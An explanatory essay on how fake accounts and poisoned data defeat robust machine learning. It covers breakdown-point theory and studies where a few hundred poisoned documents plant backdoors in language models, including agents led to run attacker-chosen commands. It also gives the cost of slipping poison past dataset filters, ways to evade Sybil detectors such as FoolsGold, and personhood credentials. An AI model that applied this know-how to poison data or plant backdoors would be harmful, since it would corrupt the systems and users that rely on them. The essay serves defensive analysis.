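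The proposed remedy is *nearest neighbour mixing*. Before applying a rule, the server replaces each update with the average of the N − f updates closest to it, including itself. Honest updates then resemble one another more, so attackers have less disagreement to exploit. With mixing, all four rules reached between 70% and 79% accuracy in the worst case, a large improvement, but the best rule still lost 19 points. These figures are the highest accuracy in any round, not the final accuracy.

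### When honest participants disagree

Attackers may not even need half of the accounts to remove every guarantee. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, measure heterogeneity with two numbers, G and B. They assume that the variance of the honest gradients is at most

G² + B² × (length of the average honest gradient)².

G measures how much honest users' gradients disagree when their average is zero, which happens when the model is already the best compromise between those users. B measures how much more they disagree when the model is far from that compromise. If B is 1 and G is negligible, honest gradients typically differ from their average by up to the length of that average. The breakdown point is 1/(2 + B²), so it falls from one half when B is 0 to one third when B is 1.

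Allouah and colleagues give an example with two users and one parameter, θ. The first user's data gives a gradient of θ, which moves θ towards zero, while the second user's data doesn't affect θ, so its gradient is 0. The average is θ/2, and each gradient differs from it by θ/2, so B is 1.

This example extends to larger groups. Suppose a share p of honest users have data relevant to some question and they all agree, while the rest have nothing to contribute. Then B² is (1 − p)/p and the breakdown point is p/(1 + p), the fraction at which there are as many attackers as honest users with relevant data. The last column applies f = εh/(1 − ε) to a system with 1,000 honest accounts.

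| Honest users with relevant data | B | Breakdown point | Fake accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 | 33% | 500 |
| 20% | 2 | 17% | 200 |
| 10% | 3 | 9% | 100 |

The proof of the general result has a similar structure. One group of f participants strongly wants the model at one point, another group of f strongly wants it at a different point, and the remaining N − 2f barely care. Either of the first two groups may be the attackers. The honest participants are a majority, but most of them have preferences too weak to show which group is honest.

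A language model may be trained on text from a billion people, but only a few dozen of them may have written about the mayor of a particular small town. An attacker who wants to change what the model learns about her only has to outnumber those few dozen.

Heterogeneity also raises the error when the share of attackers is below the breakdown point. The unavoidable error is proportional to G² × f/(N − (2 + B²)f). With 30% attackers, increasing B from 0 to 1 raises the fraction from 0.75 to 3.

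To test the theory, Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest workers images of only one digit and added attackers who sent reversed gradients. With nearest neighbour mixing and any of the same four rules, training failed once there were four attackers, which made them more than a quarter of all workers.

Their results were more encouraging in another experiment, where seven honest workers with one data point each trained a linear regression alongside three attackers. Robust training succeeded against four standard attacks, although earlier theory offered no guarantee for this case. Worst-case theory can therefore exaggerate the danger. Allouah and colleagues call the earlier error bounds for heterogeneous data "essentially vacuous" because those bounds predicted far worse results than experiments produced.

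### Recent theory on high attacker fractions

If honest data is alike, guarantees hold up surprisingly well almost until one half. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, assume that all honest data comes from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each of d dimensions. An attacker inspects this data and then replaces a fraction ε of it. They prove that the smallest squared error that any method can guarantee is, up to a constant factor, the larger of

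σ²d/(N(1 − 2ε)) and σ²ε² log(e/(1 − 2ε)).

The left-hand term is the ordinary error from having limited data, but with N(1 − 2ε) data points instead of N. In effect, each fake cancels one honest data point. If 900 of 2,000 accounts are fake, the data is about as informative as data from 200 honest accounts.

The right-hand term is the error that remains however much data there is. Its square root, ignoring the constant factor, is about 0.11σ at 10% attackers, 0.42σ at 30%, 0.82σ at 45% and 1.09σ at 49%. This error does not depend on the number of dimensions, so with a trillion parameters, σ equal to 1 and one attacker in a thousand, it is about 0.001, compared with 1,000 in El-Mhamdi and colleagues' example. (Even with a billion users and no attackers, the ordinary error would be about 32.) The difference between 0.001 and 1,000 comes from the assumption about how alike honest users are.

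This result concerns what is statistically possible. The method may use the number of fakes and σ. Peng and Neykov prove it with a tournament between candidate answers, not with a rule that federated systems use. They note that when more than half are fakes, the natural alternative is list-decodable learning, which returns several candidate answers instead of one.

Other recent papers question whether the overall attacker fraction is the right measure. In federated learning, the server receives updates from only some clients in each round, and *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) points out that attackers can form a majority in one round even if they are a minority overall. When that happens, no rule that uses only that round's updates can identify the honest ones. If 30% of clients are attackers and the server picks ten at random, attackers have a majority in about one round in 21. With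 50 clients per round, this happens about once in 1,070 rounds, but the chance of it happening at least once in 1,000 rounds is about 61%. The paper proposes that the server combine new updates with those that absent clients sent earlier.

*Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) observes that attackers who don't take part in a round can't harm it, however many there are. But fake clients can be available all the time, while real devices come and go. Suppose a system has 1,000 honest clients, each available a tenth of the time, and 111 fakes that are always available. The fakes are 10% of all clients but about 53% of those available at a typical moment.

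The theorems discussed so far also treat every participant as equally suspect. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) studies data points with different chances of being corrupt and proposes methods that give less weight to the more suspect ones. In the extreme case it identifies, where at most one data point has a corruption chance of one half or less, no method does much better than guessing within the known range. An operator with good information about which accounts are suspect may therefore cope with a higher fraction of attackers than one who knows only the total.

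### Objections and replies

One objection is that these theorems assume attackers can send any vector, while someone who can only post on a platform is limited to data poisoning.

*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that false data can do as much harm as false gradients in certain systems, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite this proof in reply. The proof concerns personalised federated learning, in which each user gets a separate model and the system also learns a shared one. It assumes that, given enough data from a user, the system will very probably learn something close to what that user wants. An attacker can exploit this guarantee by inventing preferences and supplying plenty of data that fits them. The system then learns those preferences, and they influence the shared model.

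This answers the objection for simple models, such as the linear and logistic regressions for which they proved the guarantee. The answer is weaker for large neural networks, because the proof relies on conditions, including convexity, that such networks do not satisfy. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) says in its subtitle that Byzantine failures hurt generalisation (performance on new data) more than data poisoning does, so the two threats aren't interchangeable in every respect. Bareilles and colleagues, however, stress that data poisoning applies widely, since it can happen even when a single machine does all the training and, with large language models, even indirectly.

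Another objection is that developers train large models on documents they collect and filter, rather than by giving each user one vote. They later adjust the models using smaller, more carefully chosen datasets.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that in most applications a developer can trace each data point to the person or account that supplied it, and that their analysis also covers cases where part of a user's data is corrupt. Counting documents instead of users can even help an attacker, because the standard training objective adds up the error over all data points and so gives more weight to accounts that post more. If 1,000 honest accounts post once a day and 111 fakes post nine times a day, the fakes are 10% of the accounts but supply half of the posts. An attacker can produce the extra posts inexpensively by using a program to write them.

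The theorems don't model filtering, which could remove many of those posts. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that later adjustment on better data reduces harm, but object that it guarantees nothing, since a model may behave well in tests and badly when someone phrases a question unexpectedly. They are right, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't by itself show that an attack would survive the adjustment.

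El-Mhamdi and colleagues also consider their own model of attackers too optimistic. Real people post hate speech and misinformation without being paid, and disinformation campaigns encourage them by liking and sharing posts that fit their message. These people count as honest in the formula for ε, so even a perfect robust rule would learn from what they post. They recommend certifying the people who supply data, ideally with proof of personhood, which would give each human a single verifiable identity. This could reduce the number of fake accounts, but it would not stop a campaign from spreading its message through real people.

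## The view that the number of poisoned items matters more than their share

In the experiments in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that roughly the same number of poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in a language model however much honest text it learned from. Size therefore gave little protection against backdoors. Both views described so far imply that size does protect a system, because they measure attackers by their share of the participants or the data.

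### 250 documents

Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter (a token is a word or part of one), a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

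The backdoor caused a model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. To test for it, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the *perplexity* of the results. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict token by token, so it is low for ordinary prose and high for gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

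The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

Testing only three counts gives a coarse estimate of how many poisoned items the attack needs. The number is somewhere between 100 and 250 for each model, so it could have grown by a factor of up to 2.5 without the test detecting it. But if the attack required a fixed share, the number would have had to grow about 22-fold between those two datasets, which the results rule out.

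The larger models were trained on more data, but they also learn more from each example, which may have offset the dilution. The runs on half and double the data avoid this problem but cover only a fourfold range of dataset sizes, so the smaller experiments at a fixed model size are important.

In one of these, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, not on how many honest ones came in between. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training step made each less effective, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate steps.

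They found the same pattern in *fine-tuning*, the later training on a smaller dataset that turns a raw model into an assistant. Here the backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. According to a formula they fitted to the results, the attacker would need about three more examples after this hundredfold increase, though they warn that other formulas might fit as well. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80% at every dataset size. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

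The number of poisoned examples needed is constant only for a given way of training. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the model, cut the number from 90 to 20. Order also matters, and poisoned examples worked best when spread throughout fine-tuning. Those placed at the start mostly failed because the clean examples that followed erased the backdoor, and those placed at the end worked only when there were about 100 or more.

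### Why a fixed number can be enough

A language model learns what tends to follow a given piece of text. Suppose b poisoned documents and m honest documents contain the trigger. The model learns directly what follows the trigger only from these documents, and the attacker's share of them is b/(b + m). If no honest author uses the trigger, m is zero and the attacker's share is 100%, whether the dataset has 6 billion tokens or 260 billion.

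This is an extreme version of the small-town mayor case, because the attacker has no competing documents to outnumber. He still needs enough documents for the model to pick up the pattern, but that number depends on how the model learns, not on how much unrelated text is in the training data.

Training on honest data also does little to remove the backdoor, because the backdoor can leave accuracy on that data almost unchanged. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) contains a short proof of this for programs that classify molecules, and the argument applies to any classifier. A backdoored classifier can behave identically to a clean one except that it gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger is present. On honest data, it can then make extra mistakes only where the trigger occurs naturally and the chosen answer is wrong. If that happens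 in one honest item in a million, the backdoor lowers accuracy by at most 0.0001 percentage points, which no ordinary test would detect.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer some theoretical support from a model of a single artificial neuron. They ask how strong a trigger must be when the attacker has poisoned a share π of one class of data. If the neuron can't learn new features, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2), so cutting the share a hundredfold requires a trigger ten times as strong. If it can learn them, the strength grows only as π^(−1/4), and the same cut requires a trigger about three times as strong. This helps explain why modern networks are easy to backdoor with little data. It doesn't prove that a constant number of poisoned items suffices, because the share still matters in their formulas and the analysis assumes unlimited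 data.

### Where honest data competes

The share matters again when the attacker wants to change something that honest data also covers. If the film with ten honest ratings had 1,000 instead, still averaging 4, eleven fake zeros would lower the mean only to 3.96. If honest authors have written 10,000 documents about a vaccine, 250 false ones make up 2.4% of the relevant documents, but only 0.25% if honest authors have written 100,000.

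*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about systems that look up documents before answering a question. If five of the retrieved documents are poisoned, retrieving more honest ones may dilute or override them.

An experiment on opinions gives less clear evidence. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on small amounts of text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often the models preferred statements that favoured the attacker's choice. This rate shifted by 9.5 percentage points in a model with 65 million parameters and 0.01% poisoned tokens, and by 11.1 points in a model with 709 million parameters and 0.001% poisoned tokens. The larger model trained on about eleven times as much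 text, so both models trained on roughly 270,000 poisoned tokens.

In this pair, the count predicts the shift better than the share does, even though the subject is a matter of opinion. The models differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the count. Honest text may also rarely compare these companies so directly, in which case the attacker again faced little competition.

### A guarantee stated in counts

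Some defences guarantee robustness to a certain number of poisoned items rather than a certain share. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and lets the classifiers vote. A fixed calculation on each item's content alone determines its part, so adding an item changes only one part and therefore at most one vote.

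Suppose 250 classifiers classify a photograph of a road sign, and 160 vote for "stop", 60 for "speed limit" and 30 for other signs. At worst, one poisoned item can turn a "stop" vote into a "speed limit" vote, which narrows the gap of 100 by two. Fifty such items produce a tie at 110 votes each. "Stop" is therefore certain to survive 50 added items if ties go to "stop", and 49 if they don't. Altering an existing item counts as two changes, because it removes an item from one part of the training data and may add one to another.

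The proof does not assume that honest people agree or that attackers are a minority. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the proof also covers backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on a model trained on clean data. The difficulty is that each classifier is trained on very little data. The last column below gives the number of added or removed images that the vote provably withstands while still classifying at least half of the test images correctly.

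| Dataset | Classifiers | Training images for each | Accuracy without an attack | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1,200 | 50 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST (digits) | 3,000 | 20 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 89.2% | 20 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 50 | 1,000 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 250 | 200 | 55.7% | 5 |

For handwritten digits this is a useful guarantee, but for photographs it is weak, and using more classifiers makes it weaker still.

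Exceeding the road sign's guarantee also looks inexpensive. If a poisoned item costs ten cents, the 51 items needed would cost $5.10. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, for about $60. That is about 40,000 items at 0.15 cents each, so 51 items would cost about eight cents. An attack that exceeds the guarantee could still fail, since every item would have to flip a different classifier's vote, but the developer would no longer have proof that it fails.

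Even a unanimous vote of k classifiers can withstand at most k/2 poisoned items. To be safe against the $60 attack, a developer would need at least 80,000 classifiers, each trained on 5,000 of the images. A developer could instead assign all of an account's items to the same classifier. The guarantee would then cover a certain number of malicious accounts, however many items each one posted, so the protection would depend on what an account costs.

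More honest data does help here. If each classifier needs 50 images, doubling the dataset doubles the number of classifiers and so the number of poisoned items they can withstand. The limit is therefore a share of the dataset, at most one item in 100, or one in 2,000 if each classifier needs 1,000 images. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each item to train several classifiers. But large improvements may be impossible. If the unproven claim in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, this kind of voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the base learner needs as little data as possible.

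### Whether backdoors survive later training

Souly and colleagues measured their main results before the training that turns a model into an assistant, and their follow-up suggests that this training can remove a backdoor. They took the Pythia models that switched to German and trained them to answer German questions in English, which reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced it to below 30%. But this training targeted the planted behaviour quite directly, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't be sure of doing the same.

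Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more realistic sequence. They poisoned 0.1% of the original training data, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor, which made an agent run a command of the attacker's choice, survived every later stage in the largest model (4 billion parameters). When the trigger was text that could appear in an ordinary request, the agent produced the harmful command in 50.9% of attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests. With a rare string as the trigger, the figures were 1.8% and 10.5%.

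The clean data taught these agents to use a computer but never contradicted the planted rule, which may be why the rule survived. By contrast, most of the shift in opinion that Graf and colleagues produced disappeared after fine-tuning. In their largest model, the shift fell from 19 points to less than 3 at the highest poisoned share.

### Whether harmful behaviour follows the same rule

The result with 250 documents involved a simple behaviour, writing gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that this does not show that an attacker could plant a complex policy for stealing data in a leading model, which would also be much larger than 13 billion parameters. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that compliance with harmful requests also depends on the number of poisoned items more than their share, but those experiments started with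 an already trained assistant.

For harmful commands planted in the original training data, Hu and colleagues found that 250 documents achieved nothing at any size they tried. Their 0.1% share corresponds to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many. They also trained three models with 50,000 documents each, using the rare trigger:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Requests with at least one success in 32 attempts |
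|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The three success rates don't fit the view that only the count matters, since they would then be about equal, or the view that only the share matters, since the smallest model would then have the highest rate. But each row is a single run, and chance affects the results a lot. When Hu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model three times with a 0.1% share, the results ranged from 3.8% to 20%. The runs are too noisy to refute the rule that only the count matters, but they don't support applying the figure of 250 to harmful actions.

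### Whether poisoned documents reach the training data

Souly and colleagues placed the documents in the dataset themselves, whereas a real attacker has to get them past the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance of doing this with comments on web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages in a sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In simulations, 71.9% of the comments they inserted survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters of one openly documented dataset. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.13% chance that an attacker could get a poisoned version of a given page into the dataset. To get 250 poisoned pages in, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages, of which only about 6,300 would have comments. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting.

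Graf and colleagues didn't post their comments on real websites, many of which may block automated comments, and other developers may filter differently. The figure of 250 also doesn't apply directly to comments. Theirs averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the 2025 experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments contain only a few percent as much poisoned text as 250 of those documents. When they had a language model rewrite the text, as some developers do with their training data, the gibberish attack lost its signal, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived.

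## The view that accounts can be made scarce again

If robust learning fails because one person can open a thousand accounts, a platform can try to stop those accounts from counting as a thousand people. Attackers would then be a minority again, and the guarantees of rules such as the median and Krum would hold. The platform can check an account's connections, its similarity to other accounts, or whether a separate person controls it. Generative models threaten some of these checks much more than others.

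### Counting friendships

Fake accounts can befriend one another without limit, but a friendship with an honest user needs that user's consent. Gong, Frank and Mittal (2013), in *SybilBelief*, call a link between a fake and an honest user an *attack edge*. If there are few attack edges, the network consists of an honest region and a fake region joined only by those edges.

A *random walk* from an honest account moves to one of its friends at random, then to one of that friend's friends, and so on. If a million honest users have ten honest friends each, and fake accounts have 1,000 friendships with them in total, a step from an honest account leads to a fake one about once in 10,000 times. A walk of 20 steps therefore has about a 0.2% chance of ending among the fakes. The number of fakes hardly matters, because a walk can reach them only through those 1,000 friendships.

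SybilLimit, which Yu, Gibbons and colleagues published in 2008, turns this into a guarantee. An honest user who wants to check a newcomer sends out many short random walks, and the newcomer does the same. The honest user accepts the newcomer if one of his walks and one of the newcomer's end on the same friendship. He also limits how many newcomers he accepts through each of his walks. In a well-connected network of n honest users, walks of about log n steps are long enough for honest users to accept each other. SybilLimit guarantees that honest users accept only about log n fakes per attack edge, however many fakes exist.

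For a million users, log n is about 14. If we ignore the constant factor that the bound leaves out, an attacker with 1,000 attack edges can get about 14,000 fakes accepted, or 1.4% of all accepted accounts. To control half of the accepted accounts, an attacker would need about 72,000 friendships with honest users. The difficulty of an attack therefore depends on how hard it is to befriend honest users rather than how hard it is to create accounts. Befriending them used to require a person to spend time charming strangers.

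Generative models could make those friendships easier to win. If a million fakes need 72,000 friendships with honest users, only about one fake in 14 has to win one. If every fake wins one, the bound excludes none of them. A language model that keeps up thousands of friendly conversations at once would not need to be very persuasive to achieve this.

Attack edges were not always rare even before such models existed. Gong and colleagues cite research that found few enough for these methods to work on Tuenti, an invitation-only Spanish network, but too many on RenRen, then the largest social network in China. They conclude that the methods should not be used on friendship networks like RenRen's.

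The average user's caution matters less if fake accounts can target the users who are least cautious. *More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) divides users into those who reject friend requests from fakes and those who accept them. In one of the attacks it models, fakes are more likely to send requests to users who have already accepted other fakes. The paper proposes that the platform also identify these users, for example by sending a limited number of test requests from a dummy account, and then give less weight to the links that lead to them. A more convincing persona would presumably lead some of the cautious users to accept requests too.

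### What Facebook measured

The best evidence that friendships can expose fakes comes from Facebook. *Friend or Faux* (Breuer, Eilat and Weinsberg, 2020) introduced SybilEdge, an algorithm that judges new accounts by their first friend requests. For each person who receives a request, it considers how often fakes and real users send requests to that person, and how often that person accepts requests from each group. It doesn't assume that fakes have few honest friends.

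SybilEdge combines these facts with Bayes' rule. It starts with the odds that a new account is fake and multiplies them, for each request, by

(r_S / r_B) × (probability of this response to a fake / probability of this response to a real user),

where r_S and r_B are the chances that a fake and a real user would approach this person. Suppose 5% of new accounts are fake, so the odds are 1 to 19. A new account approaches someone whom fakes are 1.5 times as likely to choose, and who accepts 80% of requests from real users but only 40% from fakes. This person rejects the request. The odds rise by a factor of 1.5 × 0.6/0.2, or 4.5. After three such rejections, the probability that the account is fake is about 83%. A person who accepts everybody contributes a response factor of 1, so a fake gains nothing from collecting indiscriminate friends.

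Breuer and colleagues trained the algorithm on three months of Facebook data and tested it on accounts that were at most a week old. For accounts that had sent more than 15 friend requests, it reached an AUC of 0.91, meaning it had a 91% chance of rating a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real user. Guessing gives 0.5. In a separate test in a country with about a million users, the best older method, SybilBelief, peaked at 0.77 and did no better than guessing on accounts with more than 45 requests. Many of those fakes looked well connected because they had befriended people who accept anyone.

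This was an offline test, and the correct labels came from Facebook's other classifiers. It shows that SybilEdge can predict those labels within days, but a fake account that all the other classifiers missed would be counted as real.

The test also predates current chatbots, and the formula shows how they could make the algorithm less effective. If people respond to a fake exactly as they would to a real user, the response factor is 1. If the fake also approaches the same people as real users do, the other factor is 1 as well, and the algorithm learns nothing. By 2020, nearly two-thirds of Facebook users already accepted fakes and real users at rates within a factor of 1.5 of each other. When the algorithm used only responses, its AUC fell to 0.80.

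Even a detector that keeps its accuracy only makes an attack more expensive. Suppose a platform uses one that removes 70% of fakes but also 10% of honest users, which is plausible with an AUC of about 0.9. With 1,000 honest users and 50 fakes, the attacker fraction falls from 4.8% to 1.6%. But an attacker who registers 3,000 fakes still has 900 left, as many as the remaining honest users. The detector triples the number of accounts an attacker needs to match the honest users, which is a good defence if accounts are expensive, but not if they cost a few cents each.

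### Discounting accounts that act alike

Federated learning servers usually have no friendship network to use. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) introduced FoolsGold, which uses only the updates that clients send. It assumes that fake clients with a shared goal push the model in more similar directions than honest clients do, because honest clients have different data.

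The server adds up everything each client has sent so far and computes the *cosine similarity* of every pair of totals, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each client's weight is 1 minus its highest similarity to any other client. The server then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1.

Suppose each of 990 fakes has a similarity of 0.98 to its closest match, and each of ten honest clients has a similarity of 0.2 to its closest match. After rescaling, each fake has a weight of 0.025 and each honest client has a weight of 1. The fakes still outweigh the honest clients, with a total weight of 24.75 against 10. FoolsGold therefore applies another function that pushes low weights down to 0 and high ones up to 1, which leaves these fakes with no influence. FoolsGold also restores some weight to honest clients that resemble a fake, since fakes usually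 resemble each other even more.

Fung and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits with ten honest clients, each of which held images of one digit. The attacker wanted the model to read 1s as 7s. Under plain averaging, two fake clients were enough to make the model misread 96% of the 1s, because only one honest client had images of 1s. FoolsGold prevented the attack even with 990 fakes, which made up 99% of the clients. When Fung and colleagues switched off the function that pushes low weights to 0, the attack succeeded.

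Krum relies on honest clients sending similar updates, but FoolsGold relies on them sending different ones, so it benefits from the heterogeneity that weakens most robust rules. However, it may mistake honest clients with similar updates for colluding attackers, and in one test it wrongly penalised an honest client. It is also weakest against a single attacker, because no other attacker is sending similar updates. Fung and colleagues dealt with this by adding Multi-Krum, set to expect one attacker. FoolsGold also requires the server to see each client's updates, so it can't be used with the encryption methods that hide them to protect users' privacy.

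An attacker who knows how FoolsGold works can make his fakes look less alike. He can add random noise to one fake's update and subtract the same noise from another's, which makes the two look dissimilar without changing their sum. FoolsGold resisted this attack once it compared only the parameters that mattered most to the model's answers. An attacker can also measure the similarity among his own fakes and send poisoned updates only when it is low enough. This second attack worked with a strict enough threshold, but it took at least ten fakes for every honest client with opposing data. Against plain averaging, an attacker needs only slightly more than one.

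Generative models make it easy to vary wording, which is a serious problem for filters that look for repeated text. The effect on FoolsGold is less clear, because FoolsGold compares how accounts' updates change the model. A thousand differently worded reviews that all call a restaurant dirty may still push a model in much the same direction. In tests on digits and faces with five fakes, the attack's success rate never exceeded 1% at any level of overlap tested between clients' data. But those fakes all shared the simple aim of relabelling one category. If each account gave a different reason for avoiding the restaurant, their updates might differ as much as those of honest customers, but experiments with relabelled images can't show whether they would.

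### One credential per person

Friendships and updates are only indirect evidence about who runs an account. Proof of personhood, the one-identity-per-human check that El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend, is more direct and need not reveal who anyone is. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argue for it in *Personhood credentials* because they think the usual checks no longer keep accounts scarce. People can get virtual phone numbers and virtual payment cards, AI can forge a selfie with a driving licence, and criminals can buy photographs of real people holding their passports.

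To get a personhood credential, a person shows an issuer evidence that depends on something done offline, such as appearing in person or obtaining a passport. The issuer checks that it hasn't already given this person a credential and then issues one, which the person keeps on a phone.

When the person later signs up to a website, the phone sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic proof that here shows the phone holds a valid credential nobody has used on this site before, and reveals nothing else. The site knows the person only by a pseudonym specific to that site. If the site bans someone, that person can't return with a new account, but neither the site nor the issuer can tell what the person does elsewhere.

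Adler and colleagues base this defence on AI's inability to pass as a human offline or break modern cryptography. Unlike the other defences, it doesn't depend on fakes being unconvincing or repetitive, so better chatbots don't weaken it directly. Better deepfakes, however, would weaken an issuer that enrols people by video. They argue for such a system but don't test it, so their paper gives no measurement of how many fake accounts it would stop.

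Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single one can shut a person out. A site that accepts three issuers may then have up to three accounts per person. If attackers use all three and honest people use one, attackers hold half of the accounts once they make up a quarter of the people. This guarantee is much weaker than with one account per person, but far better than with no limit.

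### World ID

The most prominent system in use is World ID, from a project co-founded by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A device called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to establish that they are human and haven't enrolled before. According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s ‘World’ verification project to help Tinder, Zoom users*, a lower tier of verification reads the chip in a government identity document.

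In April 2026 the project announced that it was extending World ID on Tinder to markets including the United States, a year after a pilot in Japan that gave verified users a profile badge. It also announced integrations with Zoom and Docusign, and a way for musicians to reserve concert tickets for verified humans. By October, World ID was available to all of Zoom's business customers, as Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*. The same month, World launched tools for banks, which Singal (2026) describes in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*.

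These launches show that companies are willing to offer the check, but not how much it reduces fake accounts. To measure that, a platform would need to compare the share of fakes before and after the launch, preferably alongside a similar country without the check. Demand is also hard to judge from the early adopters. Torpey notes that some of the financial firms first in line for the Zoom version, or their cryptocurrency arms, had bought World's digital token, so they may profit if World ID spreads.

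Optional verification badges also don't help a robust learning method by themselves, because an attacker can still open as many unverified accounts as he likes. The attacker fraction falls only if the developer ignores unverified accounts or gives them much less weight.

### Renting a credential

A credential proves that a human enrolled, but that human may let somebody else use it. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear if a credential can open unlimited accounts. People would verify an account and then hand it to a program, much as workers now solve CAPTCHAs for bots at a fraction of a cent each.

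Suppose a town has 10,000 credential holders and 2% of them will rent theirs out. One buyer rents all 200 and uses them to influence a model that learns from residents' opinions. The other 9,800 are honest, but not all of them take part.

| Share of honest holders who take part | Honest participants | Rented credentials | Attacker fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9,800 | 200 | 2% |
| 20% | 1,960 | 200 | 9% |
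| 10% | 980 | 200 | 17% |
| 2% | 196 | 200 | 51% |
| 1% | 98 | 200 | 67% |

The size of the town doesn't affect the last column. If everyone takes part, the buyer's share is only 2%, which most robust rules can handle. But he gets a majority when honest participation is as low as the rate of renting, and few people rate films or comment on planning applications. If the site accepts credentials from three issuers and each renter supplies three, the buyer's share at 10% participation rises from 17% to 38%.

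Who is eligible matters even more. If the site accepts credentials from a whole country with a million holders, the buyer can rent 20,000 of them and overwhelm all the town's honest residents. A credential that also proved where its holder lives would prevent this, but it would reduce privacy somewhat.

The 2% figure is an assumption, and the true rate would depend on what a buyer pays and what a renter risks. Adler and colleagues propose that credentials expire or that holders regularly prove they still have them, so that a buyer can't pay once and keep one forever. Sites could also ban a credential after abuse. Both measures deter people who value their own access, but a ban does little to deter someone who never meant to use the site. The stronger reply is that renting still limits the attacker's supply. He has to find more people willing to rent out their credentials, whereas if sites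 didn't require credentials he could create another 10,000 accounts by running a program for longer.

### Exclusion, privacy and power

About 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. Adler and colleagues suggest offering several kinds of issuer and keeping basic services open to people without a credential. Excluding people also weakens robust learning, because it reduces the number of honest participants. If requiring a credential drove away half of the 980 honest participants in the town, the buyer's share would rise from 17% to 29%. The model would also learn less about the people who left.

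The cryptography keeps a person's accounts separate, but websites can still track people in other ways, such as through their browsers. Some people may stay silent because they fear that the credential identifies them. A hostile government could also deny credentials to dissidents. Adler and colleagues reply that without such a system, institutions overwhelmed by bots may demand full legal identification, which would be worse for privacy. This comparison is reasonable if those are the only two options, but a site can also accept some fakes and limit the harm they do.

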